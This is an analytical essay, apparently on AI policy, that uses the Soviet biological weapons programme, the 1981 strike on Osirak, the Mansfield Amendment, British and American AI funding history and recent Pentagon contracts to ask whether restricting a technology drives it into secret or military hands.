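The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread them. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and an outsider who found the anthrax would have to work out what it was for.

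The Convention did not provide for international inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the original British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

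### The Soviet programme before the treaty

The Soviet military's biological weapons programme dates from 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes its early history, drawing on interviews that Zilinskas and Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists. Several of these scientists considered American publications the main reason for the programme's build-up in the 1950s. The publications were an article and a book on germ warfare that Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the wartime American programme, wrote soon after 1945.

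By the late 1960s the programme had stalled. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and according to one of its scientists the military command considered closing it. Soviet biology was also in poor condition because Stalin and then Khrushchev, persuaded by the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, had suppressed genetics until 1964.

When genetics was suppressed, some geneticists kept working under false pretences in institutes of physics and chemistry, whose directors protected them. One of the leading centres of Soviet molecular biology grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had close ties to the nuclear programme, but its research remained basic biology. The suppression also left the biological weapons programme with few competent people to recruit. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, and Zilinskas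 thinks this may have been the more important reason for the programme's failure to advance. This is evidence that severely restricting civil research can hold back military research too.

### Biopreparat

Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to revive the programme, wanted money for civil science. He was gifted and rose quickly through both the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party, and by the early 1970s he was advising the Politburo. He knew that Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms and that Soviet ones were far behind. He is supposed to have said that the party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate. His main ally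 in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the existing programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought it useless.

The leadership made the decision between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg dates its approval of a "massive expansion" to the end of 1971. A top-secret edict that year created Biopreparat, which looked like a civil producer of medicines and vaccines but reported to the army's General Staff. The disguise was good because the Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so new fermentation plants and newly hired biologists were not unusual. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, and civil institutes received some of the funding that Ovchinnikov had wanted.

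Military money took the place of civil money here, which is one way restriction might militarise a field. But civil money was short because of Soviet priorities and Lysenko's legacy, not the Convention, which did not exist yet.

Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because people count different things. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and whose memoir is *Biohazard*, described more than forty sites. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The Federation of American Scientists gives a peak staff of 25,000 to 32,000, with about 10,000 more in the Defence Ministry's own laboratories. It also reports that Biopreparat's staff split their efforts about evenly between new weapons and work on cures and antidotes. Many of them may therefore never have worked on a weapon.

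Most of what outsiders know comes from former employees of Biopreparat. In an earlier article, Zilinskas warned that their testimony covered only the ostensibly civilian part of the work and that the Defence Ministry's part was larger and more important. Nobody has published a reliable headcount for 1970 to compare with the later ones, but the amount of military biology clearly rose a great deal. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested thirteen agents and the means of delivering them. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

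The genetic engineering was slower to produce results. According to Leitenberg, the stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains in 1990, almost twenty years after the programme began. Isolated researchers may progress slowly, as advocates of driving AI underground expect, but scientists trained under Lysenko would probably have been slow anyway.

### How the secret came out

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and dozens of people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious, but the Convention gave them no right to visit the plant. The army soon closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Sverdlovsk institute predated the Convention, as its first scientists had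 started work there in 1949.

Proof came ten years later from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's large institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March and Leitenberg to late October.) American and British officials asked Moscow to end the programme in March 1990 and raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators obstructed the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to denying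 that the programme was offensive.

The Soviet government kept tens of thousands of people at work on banned weapons for some seventeen years before a senior insider left, so even a large secret project may not come to light quickly. Civil cover is much of the reason this one did not, because a vaccine factory and a germ-weapons factory can look alike from the outside. The same is true of civilian and military data centres.

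### Did the ban cause the growth?

Alibek calls it ironic that the programme's great period began when Moscow endorsed the Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* also dates the expansion to the time of the signing. However, the leadership had approved the expansion before it signed. It could already have foreseen a treaty, so the order of events does not entirely rule out that the treaty influenced the decision.

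Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision. The programme already had an institutional base, and civil industry could hide its growth. Influential scientists were lobbying for it. The army wanted any new technology the West had, and its planners hoped germ weapons would improve the military balance with the United States and China. Finally, there was a good chance of keeping the work secret. The treaty is relevant only to the last reason, and its effects were mixed. The Soviet Union could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having, but it could hope to surprise enemies who had no defence against them.

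The Convention did make the work more secret. Zilinskas writes that biological weapons had a higher classification than nuclear ones because they were about to become illegal. The closed programme became a covert one, but it had already been military for more than forty years.

Distrust of the United States also contributed, though it is hard to say how much. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were continuing their weapons work in private companies and universities. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew this was false but may not have passed that on, and Smirnov could use the supposed American programme to persuade doubtful generals.

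Americans had helped to create the suspicion. After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The rest of the government apparently did not know about the operation at first, and stopped it by mid-1971. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish". After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, he concluded that it had not affected their government's decision, though some other accounts give it more weight.

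The American withdrawal may not have made much difference either way. In August 1967, when the American programme was legal and publicly known, a top-secret Soviet decree reviewed its apparent successes and called for corresponding preparations. Soviet advocates of germ weapons thus used a real American programme to argue their case, and later used a nonexistent one in the same way.

The United States is the better example for people who favour restriction. President Nixon ended its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the treaty. The government destroyed its stockpiles in front of journalists and turned laboratories over to civil research. Soviet intelligence looked for a hidden American programme but found none. As far as anyone knows, offensive work in the United States fell to almost nothing and did not reappear under another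 sponsor.

Nixon gave up weapons that his own officials thought had little military use, and he kept a large nuclear arsenal. His decision is evidence that a state can stop when it wants to, while the Soviet case is evidence that a treaty without inspections will not stop a state that wants to continue. Ralph Merkle's argument that the responsible give up first fits the American decision, but it does not explain why the Soviet work grew. That growth is better explained by Ovchinnikov's search for money and the army's willingness to provide it.

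### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the reactor, and French technicians would be there every day. But Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly that buying it was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor before it began operating.

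*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources, including interviews with several scientists from the programme, to give a history of what followed the attack on Osirak. According to iranians.global, Braut-Hegghammer described Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapon as "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam may have wanted a bomb, but he had not built an organisation to make one. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but despite great inefficiency the country was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later.

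The New Statesman quotes a 2010 article in which she dates the new programme to September 1981, three months after the strike. The programme had its own organisation and staff, ample funding and clear orders from Saddam.

Reiter had already reached a similar view from scientists' memoirs in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). That September, he reports, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, imprisoned since 1979 on suspicion of ties to the opposition, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the non-proliferation treaty. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings, hide the heat they gave off, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave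 the structure standing.

The two accounts differ about the years before 1981. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, which would mean that the strike enlarged a weapons programme instead of creating one. His source for the order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability is disputed. Braut-Hegghammer's later research draws on more Iraqi sources and seems more reliable. In both accounts, the work became more secret and more clearly military within months of the strike.

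### Where the staff and money figures come from

Writers on Osirak often repeat that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter uses these figures and, in a note, cites Hamza's February 2003 appearance on CNN's *Crossfire* and Jafar's memoir, but does not say which source supports which number.

Hamza's account would not be enough evidence on its own. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, himself a defector, called him a "professional liar". The former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once written an article with him, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Others, including a former director of the CIA, defended him. Jafar, who came to run the programme, was in a much better position than Hamza to know about it.

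The figures also do not establish that yearly spending rose twenty-five times. A statement with the same figures, reproduced in the encyclopaedia article *Operation Opera*, compares one sum "invested" before the strike with a larger "investment" after it, and neither is an annual budget. Other sources give lower figures. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase in both scientists and money. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people.

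Better evidence of a large programme came after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors entered Iraq. They were surprised by its size, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The programme undoubtedly grew, but nobody can say confidently by how much.

### The case that the strike delayed a bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the attack had set Iraq back by as many as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more carefully that a modest delay was enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb in 1991, and the inspections and sanctions after his defeat then kept him from getting one. Reiter considers the researcher Jeremy Tamsett's version of the case the best. Tamsett argued that without Osirak, Iraq had to give up making plutonium in a reactor and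 learn to enrich uranium, which was harder.

Much depends on how fast the reactor could have made plutonium. Reiter collected estimates that differ by a factor of 25. The most compact bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and dividing that amount by each estimated rate gives the time needed to make enough for one bomb.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
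| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

On any of these figures, Iraq could have had enough plutonium for a bomb by the late 1980s if nobody had interfered. The US Congressional Research Service was more doubtful, estimating shortly after the attack that producing enough for one warhead would most likely have taken 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Reiter's main objection is that somebody would have interfered. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on the site. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied, and Reiter expects that France would have noticed and cut off the supply.

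He adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems in designing the bomb itself. Plutonium from Osirak would not have solved them. He therefore thinks Iraq would probably have had no weapon in 1991 even without the strike.

Iraq's new route was slow but potentially more productive. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans to build 1,000 in secret. Albright later estimated that the country could have had enough material for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

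Reiter's argument relies heavily on inspections, and inspectors who visited Iraq during the 1980s did not discover the covert programme. However, they were looking at declared sites, and Osirak would have been one. A critic can also say that if inspections had kept Iraqi officials from using the reactor, they would eventually have started a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts that this might have happened but thinks the strike made it happen sooner. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done without the strike, and he also had Iran to think about, since the two countries were already at war. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike probably slowed Iraq's technical progress at first but made its government much more determined, and that by 1991 this determination had had the larger effect.

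After 1991, by contrast, inspectors could go well beyond declared sites, and Iraq did not rebuild the programme. The same government had evaded the earlier, much less intrusive restriction, but its defeat in the war may also help explain the change.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some proposals for AI rely on the threat of such attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is named after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Like Katzke and Futerman, the three writers expect a state to act against a rival that comes close to superintelligence. The threatened state might begin with spying and covert sabotage,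 then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, the argument goes, none will gain from racing for dominance.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think states are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable. They want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough of their projects to prevent panic. They do not propose that anyone attack now.

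Several critics doubt that threatening sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that nothing in AI progress is as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that sabotage might only delay a project. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies who watch chips and power stations could miss an advance in methods or mistakenly detect one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that the alternatives are worse.

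Osirak shows how one government behaved after an attack, which the comparison with nuclear missiles leaves out. Israel had escalated in much the same way, beginning with sabotage. Reiter reports that in 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores intended for Iraq, and that they may have killed engineers who worked for the programme. Iraq continued the programme, and after the later air strike it hid and dispersed the work. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* finds that such attacks may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. According to the paper, the danger is greater where the target already has advanced capabilities. Any serious competitor in AI would have them.

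An attack could militarise AI even if the target were a civil company. The company would need military protection to defend its data centres against a foreign state, and its government would want control over the locations, staff and publications of the projects it was protecting. A credible threat of attack might have the same effect. The proposal by Hendrycks and his coauthors requires rivals to be able to see one another's projects, but a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide them.

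The comparison has limits. A deterrent that works never leads to a strike, so one strike cannot disprove deterrence. Iraq could not retaliate effectively, while the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, which would make each more reluctant to attack another. A large data centre may also be harder to disguise than a hall of centrifuges. But developers can copy a trained model to another site before a strike, which is impossible with a reactor.

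### Technologies that nobody built

People who judge restriction by the cases they remember will think of cases like Biopreparat and Osirak, which are famous because something went wrong. The researcher Matthijs Maas has tried to correct for this by listing technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered, most ended without a bomb.

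Maas argues that decisions to abandon a technology are easy to overlook, because an abandoned plan, unlike a weapon that was built, may survive only in an archive. People who find such a plan tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, even when the people in charge gave it up because of its risks, a treaty or public pressure.

His list has a selection problem too, because he looked for cases of restraint. Some of the reasons for that restraint also had little to do with restriction. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and infighting among officials delayed the Indian nuclear programme. Measuring how often restriction works would require a list of all the attempts, including undiscovered covert programmes, and no such list exists. Nuclear programmes come closest to having one, because researchers have tried to count them all. Those programmes were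 usually abandoned.

Maas is cautious about drawing lessons for AI from past restraint. Restraint was easier when a technology took many years to produce anything useful, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI already earns money at every stage, many companies and governments develop it, and a great many people like using it.

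## Who pays for AI research: the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 and after

Yuri Ovchinnikov got money for Soviet biology by offering the army weapons. American AI researchers of the 1960s also relied largely on military money, but their sponsor asked for far less in return. With the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, Congress tried to reduce the military's influence on university science by limiting the research the Pentagon could fund. The law restricted military money, whereas most restrictions now proposed for AI would apply to civilian work. It could still have had the effect critics of restriction fear, because researchers who wanted to keep their Pentagon grants had a reason to make their work more military, or at least to make it sound that way.

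### ARPA's money before 1969

AI began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM supported several of the people behind it. The Air Force and the Navy gave modest funding to some of the best early programs. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) opened a computing office, and from then until the 1990s it provided most of the country's support for AI.

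The office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, argued that AI was the key to better command-and-control systems, which help officers follow a battle and direct their forces. He interpreted this broadly enough to fund research on language, graphics and automatic theorem proving. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a project on shared computers spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years, researchers there and at Carnegie and Stanford could treat their work as almost free of immediate applications.

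Civil-looking research was already commonly described in military terms. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute set up an AI centre to develop machines that could gather and send information "in a hostile environment". It built a robot, Shakey, which required basic research on planning, vision and language.

American AI research relied heavily on military money before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, though much of the work was basic science that a civilian agency could just as well have funded.

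### The law and its short life

The amendment is named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It is section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, a defence act of 19 November 1969, and it barred the Pentagon from spending the act's money on any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The section does not state its purpose. The National Research Council links the section to the Vietnam War and to public concern about the "military-industrial complex" and the military's dominance of academic science.

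The strict wording lasted less than a year. It covered money for the fiscal year that ended in June 1970, and that October Congress replaced it in *Public Law 91-441* (1970). Research now needed only "a potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. In the next section, Congress gave its opinion that the government should spend more on basic science and provide a larger share of the money through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civil funder of university research outside medicine, but the section itself provided no money.

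### What the Pentagon cut

In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the Pentagon had applied his amendment. The resulting report, GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research*, gives these results for basic research projects:

| | Reviewed | Disqualified | Percentage |
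|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million that year, about 2% of the Pentagon's basic research budget. Most of this was for projects that were already funded or that the services ran themselves, and officials cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The long-term loss was larger, because projects usually received money in instalments over many years. The Air Force also closed nearly all of its nuclear physics programme, and the Navy decided to drop its programmes in fundamental and particle physics.

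Reviewers usually disqualified a project because a civil agency was responsible for the subject or because any application was too remote. The Navy ended a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay. The Air Force stopped paying for research on the migration of whistling swans, which it had funded to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Army dropped several projects in pure mathematics.

The test was very subjective because the Pentagon never defined "a direct and apparent relationship" and each reviewer had to decide what it meant. The Army's research office rejected 28 projects that had current funding, and Army headquarters reinstated half of them. In a set of 200 Navy physics projects, the first reviewers rejected five and the final reviewers rejected 47. Officials told GAO that almost any research could be made to look relevant "by use of the proper phrases".

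The reviewers removed about 6.5% of the Pentagon's research projects as insufficiently military, and the rest continued. If they judged correctly, the law raised the military share of the Pentagon's research without adding any military work, which is the selection effect that Ralph Merkle's argument implies. The military share of university science as a whole probably fell slightly, since some of the rejected research found civilian funding and some ended.

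### What ARPA redescribed

ARPA required each project to have at least one possible military use, and it found one for every project. GAO doubted some of these uses. GAO's examples came from behavioural science, not from the AI laboratories, but one was a large computing project close to AI. Researchers at two universities were developing tools to help behavioural scientists organise data, analyse text and build models. ARPA had already provided about $4.1 million for the project and planned to provide $5.5 million more.

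ARPA justified this project by listing possible military uses for its methods. They could find harbours of a suitable depth, keep track of spare parts, search pilots' debriefings for causes of aircraft losses, and help explain why a few fighter pilots in Korea had shot down so many enemy aircraft. They could also help plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes or choose new targets in an emergency. These uses were plausible, since general methods for handling data are dual-use. But the project's stated purpose was to provide tools for behavioural science, and the auditors thought the NSF would be a more suitable sponsor.

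Describing research differently also protected AI work more generally. Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, writes that until about the mid-1970s ARPA's managers softened the amendment's effect by emphasising applications when they described computer research. A count of projects with a stated military purpose would therefore have shown a sharp rise in militarisation around 1970, even though many of the researchers were doing much the same work as before.

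This could still have consequences later. A programme that has promised better command systems gives the next manager grounds to ask where they are.

ARPA had also begun to change before Congress acted. Its director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, and had asked their staff to turn the research towards defence where possible. He saw section 203 as confirming this existing policy and adding a requirement for a written justification of every project.

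### How far the civil agency filled the gap

The NSF took over some of the research that the Pentagon could no longer support. GAO noted that the NSF's budget request for 1971 included extra money for good projects that military and other agencies had dropped. According to the National Research Council, several of the Pentagon's basic research programmes in computer science moved to the NSF, but the Council does not say how much money went with them. ARPA also transferred its university materials laboratories to the NSF in 1972.

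AI depended on military money for much longer. In 1984 the Pentagon still paid for 73% of federal basic research in AI, or $32.1 million of $44.1 million. The NSF and all other civil agencies together paid for the rest, which was clearly too little to replace ARPA's funding. Without a comparable figure for 1969, nobody can say how much of that civil share was due to the amendment.

### When the work became more applied

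The National Research Council says that ARPA's AI funding to Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much" after 1969, but that the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year project, at $3 million a year, to build systems that could recognise 1,000 words spoken by a few people in a quiet room. One system at least came close to the target and may have exceeded it, but ARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance how to test the systems. The agency ended the project without funding a planned second stage.

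The amendment was one of several reasons for the change. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme and its own budget line, which invited closer scrutiny. Researchers had also promised more than they could deliver. The strict version of the law had expired years before managers began to move money from undirected research to military missions in the mid-1970s. Its looser successor let the Secretary of Defense approve almost anything, so ARPA's own leaders must bear much of the responsibility for what they dropped.

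The amendment probably made some of the remaining AI work more applied, by giving sceptical managers and members of Congress a standard to hold it to. But it did not make AI dependent on the armed forces, which had already been its main sponsor since 1962. A law that told ARPA to stop funding university AI, and gave the NSF the same amount of money to take over, might have had the opposite result.

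### Britain after the Lighthill report

Britain, where AI funding came mainly from a civil agency, reduced its support a few years later. Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work on AI, reviewed the field at the Science Research Council's request in a report published in 1973. He credited AI's few successes more to established disciplines than to AI itself, and he was particularly harsh about robotics.

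The council then cut its support. The University of Edinburgh suffered most. Donald Michie's group there had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and that work ended. Some British researchers moved to the United States, while others continued on small grants at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The Ministry of Defence had its own laboratories but did not take over the university groups. So the research shrank and partly moved abroad, but it did not become noticeably more military at home.

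This is useful evidence against the idea that a military sponsor always appears when civil money runs out. It is weaker than it looks, however, because Lighthill had called the research disappointing, which also gave the armed forces a reason not to fund it. A defence ministry would draw a very different conclusion if AI were banned for being too powerful.

The researchers who left Britain for the United States entered a field that ARPA dominated. If some of them received military funding there, Britain's cuts moved work towards a military sponsor, though a count of British projects would not include that work. Nobody seems to have traced their later grants.

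The Lighthill report may have influenced American funding too. According to the National Research Council, the Pentagon responded by setting up a panel, which raised some of the same doubts. ARPA then moved money out of robotics. But the Council also quotes Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, as saying the report "didn't affect this country".

Large-scale government funding returned to British AI in 1983, ten years after the cuts, with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million civil programme in advanced computing. The government contributed £200 million, including about £40 million from the Ministry of Defence, and industry paid the rest. The main reason for the programme was fear of Japanese competition.

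### What the Strategic Computing Initiative asked for

In the United States, the same fear led DARPA (as ARPA was by then called) to start the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, after Japan had announced a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI, faster computers and the chips they needed. Japan's project was a commercial challenge, but the American response came from the Pentagon, which already paid for most of the research.

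DARPA chose one demonstration project for each of the three main services. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", software to advise a pilot in flight. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA meant these projects to interest the services in AI and to give researchers practical problems that would force advances in vision, speech and reasoning.

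About 60% of the money went to industry, which was new for a large AI programme. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. The contractors had trouble meeting their milestones, partly because the AI did not work well enough and partly because it was hard to fit into larger systems. In an early test in 1985, the Army's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at roughly walking pace.

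The military share of federal AI funding in the programme's first years can be calculated from National Research Council figures, which are in millions of dollars and include Strategic Computing.

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, basic research | 32.1 | 51 |
| Pentagon, applied research | 56.5 | 178 |
| Civil agencies, all research | 17 | 45 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Pentagon's share | 84% | 84% |

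Military funding rose more than two and a half times, but the military share did not change because civil agencies increased their spending at about the same rate. The kind of work changed more, with applied research rising from 58% to 69% of the federal total, and almost all of the applied money was military. The National Research Council warns that the division between basic and applied research is somewhat arbitrary, and DARPA's own spending on basic AI research also rose over these years. Still, researchers noticed that the agency had changed how it funded them.

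No restriction caused this growth. The strict Mansfield rule had been gone for thirteen years, and nobody was stopping civil agencies or companies from paying for AI. Pentagon officials had more money and could cite a foreign rival, and they used the money to ask for systems the armed services could try out.

Much of the work they funded ended up in civil use. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition under the initiative and, with the government's standards bureau, held yearly tests that companies and foreign universities also joined. In 1986, two former Carnegie students, James and Janet Baker, won the first of several DARPA contracts for their company, Dragon Systems. By 1997, the company was selling dictation software to the public.

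The military success that DARPA's supporters liked to mention was fairly mundane. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the armed forces used an AI system called DART to plan the movement of troops and supplies. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART had justified everything the agency ever spent on AI.

### Civil and military money in 2025 and 2026

In its budget request for 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress instead gave the foundation $8.75 billion in January 2026, about 3% less than the year before. During 2025 the foundation also cancelled more than 1,500 grants it had already awarded, though some recipients later got theirs back.

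These cuts are a poor test of whether restriction militarises AI, because the administration tried to spare AI. Its proposal kept the foundation's spending on AI and quantum computing at existing levels while cutting most other fields. The administration also started new civil or partly civil programmes such as the Genesis Mission. Cuts to subjects that AI draws on, such as mathematics or linguistics, could still harm it later by reducing the number of students who learn them.

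Pentagon spending on AI is large but hard to compare from year to year. The department asked for $1.8 billion for AI in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which it had not previously listed separately. The 2026 figure covers much more than the earlier ones, so the sevenfold difference does not measure growth in AI spending. About $9.4 billion of it was for uncrewed aircraft, and much of that would buy equipment, not research.

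In July 2025 the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. All four companies had plenty of civilian funding, so a lack of it does not explain why they took the contracts.

In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was ending its social science research, including 91 studies of subjects such as migration and the effects of climate change, to concentrate on its military mission. Reviewers had rejected similar work 55 years earlier at the request of Senator Mansfield, who wanted less military influence on universities, whereas the administration behind the 2025 cut wanted stronger armed forces.

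European governments are removing restrictions on military research. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, began in 2021 with about €95 billion for seven years and a rule that its projects must focus exclusively on civil applications. Their results can have military uses, but the projects are not allowed to aim for them. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a €175 billion successor for 2028 to 2034 that would accept dual-use projects. The German state of Bavaria went further in 2024 and forbade its universities to adopt "civil clauses", which are promises to do no military research.

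Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection explain most of this. If the Commission's plan succeeds, military work will probably make up a larger share of publicly funded European research because a restriction on it has ended. This suggests that a rule against military research, where funders enforce it, keeps at least some of that research from being done with civil money, although it does not disprove the claim that a ban on civil AI would push researchers towards the army.

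### The missing study

No published study appears to measure how many researchers who lost civil grants turned to defence money. The closest evidence is *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, in which the economist Tania Babina and colleagues examined temporary cuts in federal funding for particular fields at 22 American universities. Affected researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more, and companies were more likely to own the patents. Private money partly replaced the federal money. Because the study treats federal funding as a whole, it cannot show whether people moved from civil agencies to the Pentagon.

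Private money seems the more likely replacement for AI today. A computer scientist who lost an ARPA grant in 1970 had few alternatives, but many AI researchers can now join a company for more pay if they are willing to publish less. This may not hold in fields with fewer commercial uses.

The American grant cancellations of 2025 make it possible to test directly whether scientists who lose civilian funding turn to the military. The government publishes the names of people who hold NSF grants and of many who receive defence grants. A researcher could compare scientists who lost an NSF grant with similar ones who kept theirs, and count how many in each group took Pentagon money over the next few years. The count would miss classified contracts and people who left universities, and the researcher would have to check whether those who changed sponsor also changed the subject of their work.

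## Companies that limit military use: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Many AI researchers who might once have relied on ARPA now work for companies, whose managers decide how much to help the armed forces. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its employees protested. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business in 2026 because it would not drop two limits on the use of its model, Claude. Both companies restricted only military work. Critics of such refusals expect that the armed forces will turn to suppliers with fewer scruples and that the public will hear less about what those suppliers do.

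### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. People labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects in sample footage, and engineers used the labelled images to train software to find similar objects in new footage. An analyst then checked what the software had marked. Google joined as a subcontractor and helped the Pentagon use TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software. Google described the work as non-offensive, but the armed forces also use drone video to decide whom and what to attack.

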